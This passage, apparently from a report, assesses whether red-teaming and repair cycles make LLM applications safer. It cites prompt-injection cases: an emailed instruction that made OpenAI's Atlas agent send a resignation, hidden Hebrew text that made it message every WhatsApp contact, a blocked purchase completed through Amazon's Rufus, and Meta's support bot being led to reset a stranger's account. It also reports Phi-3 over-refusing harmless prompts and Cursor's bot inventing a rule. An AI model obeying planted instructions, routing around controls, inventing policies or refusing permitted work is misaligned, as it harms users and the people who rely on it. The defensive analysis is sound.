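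The new instructions failed because an attacker can make the same false claim in countless ways. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same difficulty with "AI firewalling", in which a filter is meant to separate malicious inputs from ordinary ones. The most effective real attacks now resemble scams aimed at people, so a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the information needed to check it. The adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues used against twelve published defences exploited similar weaknesses.

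OpenAI recommends looking for a source, meaning a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. At the airline, the special-request field is a source and the refund tool is a sink. The airline can't close every source, because its assistant has to read what customers write, but it can restrict the sink, as companies do with human staff. OpenAI gives the example of a support worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will inevitably mislead the worker, so the company's software limits how much the worker can refund.

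A limit works only if it covers every way of causing the same harm, as the voucher example shows. It also makes the application less convenient to use. For example, when ChatGPT's safeguard detects that the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party, it blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it.

### Attack and repair as a cycle

Model developers have published more about repeated attack and repair than companies that deploy chatbots have. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), Microsoft's account of its small Phi-3 models, is dated but describes the method clearly. Microsoft prepared safety examples, trained the models on them, ran standard evaluations, and passed the best versions to its red team, whose findings guided the next round of training. Testers used PyRIT for much of the work, checked its scores by hand, and ran the more elaborate multi-turn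 attacks themselves.

Microsoft's models produced 75% less harmful content on average after several rounds of training shaped by its red team's findings. Microsoft measured this on prompts from the same red team, so the figure doesn't show how the models would have handled unfamiliar attacks. Phi-3.5-MoE, a follow-up model, was still vulnerable to role-play spread over several messages in all four languages tested.

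The final models also refused many harmless requests. On a public test of 250 safe prompts, Phi-3-medium refused 12%, while Meta's Llama 3 8B refused 2%. Llama 3 also refused slightly more of the harmful prompts in the same test. Microsoft gives no figure for Phi-3 before the safety training, so it is unclear how many of these refusals the cycle caused.

Google DeepMind ran a similar cycle and then tested the result with new attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) planted text in emails and calendar entries to make the model send a user's private data to an attacker. They collected thousands of successful attacks on Gemini 2.0, paired each with a safe response, and used these examples in training Gemini 2.5. They included the email tool in training but left out the calendar tool to see whether the protection would carry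 over to it.

They first sent 1,799 prompts containing old attacks, using five tools absent from the training. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then let three search methods develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of each method's best attack when the private data was a passport number.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
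|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, the branching search described earlier | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic, which also writes readable text | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which adds seemingly random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training nearly eliminated the attacks that look like gibberish but did much less against readable ones. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped at the 18% result. They report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points across the six comparisons. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than its predecessor, so the table does not isolate the effect of safety training. Shi and colleagues think greater capability probably helped the readable attacks, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow planted ones better.

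Shi and colleagues added a second layer of defence by placing a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. This cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate on Gemini 2.0, which lacked the new training, was 10.8%. But the warning would also discourage an assistant from sending a passport number to a travel agent, which a user may want it to do. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning works better against their simple tests, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call, than against longer attacks.

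### OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described a cycle for hardening an agent already in public use. The agent, part of the Atlas web browser, could click, type and act on a user's logged-in accounts. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to hijack it. Like the later GPT-Red, the attacker could test and revise draft attacks before choosing a final version.

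One of its attacks was an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation instead. OpenAI used such attacks to train a new version of the agent, and used records of them to improve monitoring and other safeguards. It released the new version to all Atlas users but did not publish attack success rates from before and after, so readers cannot tell how much safer Atlas became.

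Zenity, a security company, reported another attack on Atlas to OpenAI in January 2026 and presented it at the Black Hat conference in August. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*, hidden Hebrew instructions on a newsletter sign-up page made Atlas message every contact in the user's WhatsApp account. The filters were built to catch threats in English, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. Zenity may have found the attack before the December update, so the attack doesn't prove that the update failed. OpenAI said it had since deployed a fix and would retire Atlas on 9 August, carrying the protections over to the ChatGPT app.

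In Zenity's second experiment, researchers got Atlas to put a tablet in a user's Amazon basket, but OpenAI's controls stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to buy the tablet, and Rufus did. The airline would face the same risk if its support assistant could pass requests to the rebooking agent, which has different permissions.

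OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red included before-and-after figures, which the Atlas account lacks, but they were for its models in general. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors to train each major model since GPT-5.3. Attacks that imitate the target's private reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier, with no loss of ordinary capability.

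GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But GPT-Red had supplied attacks for that model's training, so the figure measures resistance to an attacker the model had trained against. An independent team with its own methods could well succeed more often. Even so, a fall from 95% to below 10% on a known class of attack is too large to be measurement error, and companies that rent the newer model benefit without doing any training.

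### How many findings companies fix

Most of the available repair figures come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests and gains customers when AI looks risky. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, announcing its 2026 results, reports that companies fixed 38% of high-risk findings in language-model applications, the lowest share for any type of application Cobalt tests. Cobalt rated 32% of AI findings as high-risk, compared with 12% of findings overall. Lagonsin's *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (2026) says the data come from tests at more than 2,700 organisations and a survey of 450 security professionals. The count of organisations covers all types of test, so the AI results come from a smaller group.

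A year earlier, companies had fixed 21% of serious AI findings, compared with 69% of serious findings of all kinds, according to Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*. The fix rate for AI findings therefore seems to be improving from a very low level, although Cobalt's customers and the applications they submit may have changed between the two years.

The average repair also took longer in 2026. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* argues that this happened because companies used to fix only the easy faults and have now started on those that require a redesign, help from a supplier or retraining. This could raise the average even though companies are fixing more faults. For example, a company that fixes 21 easy faults in 10 days each has an average of 10 days, but if it also fixes 17 hard ones in 60 days each, its average rises to about 32 days. Slower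 work on the easy faults would raise the average too, so companies should track the two groups separately.

A fix rate has other limits as a measure of safety. A company may reasonably leave a fault in the model because it has removed the permission that made it dangerous, yet the finding could still count as unresolved. It may also close a finding after blocking only one wording of the attack. Cobalt's figures would be more useful if they showed how many repairs withstood a new attack. Still, the figures suggest that testing at many companies is closer to security theatre than to a repair cycle, since they pay for tests but leave most serious AI findings open.

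Developers give even less detail about findings from outside testers. OpenAI handled more than a dozen detailed reports from the UK AI Security Institute. Different reports led to product changes, better enforcement of its policies and further training of its filters. OpenAI does not say what share of the reported problems it fixed or how long the fixes took.

### Would a test have caught these failures?

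**Meta's support assistant.** At the end of May 2026, instructions for taking over Instagram accounts spread on Telegram. Attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official (Krebs on Security, 2026). *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) describes a video of the method. The attacker asked Meta's AI support assistant to add a new email address to someone else's account, and the assistant sent a verification code to that address. The attacker read back the code, which proved only that they controlled the new address, and the assistant then offered a button for resetting the account's password.

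A reasonable test would almost certainly have found the flaw in Meta's assistant. A tester needs only two accounts to check whether a stranger can add an address to someone else's account, and should run this check on any assistant that can reset passwords. It isn't clear from the incident whether Meta skipped the test or launched despite the result. The natural fix is a rule in the account software that sends the code only to an address already on file. Meta said on the Monday that it had fixed the problem, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day, and some attackers claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

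In April 2025, the support bot for Cursor, an AI code editor, told customers about a nonexistent rule limiting them to one device, and a co-founder had to correct the bot (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). Attack libraries would probably have missed this because the customers, like Jake Moffatt at Air Canada, were asking honest questions. A better test is to ask the bot about dozens of rules that the company has never written and check whether it says it doesn't know. Testers might not have thought to ask about device limits, but they would have had a good chance of noticing that the bot invented policies.

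In 2025 the British security firm Pen Test Partners found four flaws in the chatbot run by Eurostar, the train operator. The server checked only the latest message in a conversation, so a user could alter earlier ones to get past the guardrail, much as Mandiant's testers did at the bank. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* attributes all four flaws to familiar weaknesses in web security, so a competent test would have found them.

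The researchers reported the flaws to Eurostar on 11 June and learned on 31 July that it had no record of the report, according to Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*, which reproduces an article from The Register. Eurostar later said that it had dealt with the flaws and that customer data was never at risk. A critic writing at mldangelo objects that the researchers never showed access to another customer's data or any unauthorised action. That is a fair argument for a lower severity rating, but a company still needs a reliable way to track the reports it receives.

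These cases became public because something visible went wrong or because researchers published them, so they can't show how often testing would prevent a failure. Some well-known incidents never happened. In 2026, posts claimed that users had persuaded the support bots of McDonald's and Chipotle to write computer code. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that Chipotle told reporters the image of its bot was fake and the bot doesn't use generative AI. An unnamed source said an internal investigation had found no evidence for the McDonald's story.

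### What a fair comparison would need

The evidence that red-teaming made an application safer can be very strong for a single fault. If the payment software used to pay refunds for false schedule changes and now refuses them, the repair has closed that route to fraud. But a thief may use another route, so the repair doesn't prove that total losses will fall. To show that companies with red-teaming programmes suffer less harm than they otherwise would, researchers would need to compare them with companies that spent the money differently.

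Researchers could recruit companies about to launch similar assistants and randomly assign half to a red-teaming programme with a budget for repairs. The others would spend the same amount on ordinary engineering. Six months later, an outside team that had not seen the earlier findings would attack every assistant for the same number of days and check what each one did as well as what it wrote. The researchers would also record real losses and how well the assistants served honest customers.

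Real losses alone would be a poor measure because serious incidents are rare. If 5% of assistants caused a serious loss each year and red teaming halved that, the study would need about 900 assistants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies also miss incidents. In Cobalt's survey, one in five organisations reported an incident involving a language model in the past year, and another 18% were unsure whether they had.

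Nobody appears to have published a comparison of harm to users between applications repaired after red-teaming and similar applications left unrepaired. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each compared versions of their own models, without a similar unrepaired group, and measured successful attacks in tests instead of harm to users. A company with forty assistants could create a comparison group and still test them all. It could randomly choose twenty for its skilled testers to attack first, have an outside team attack all forty once the repairs are finished, and then send its own testers to the other twenty.
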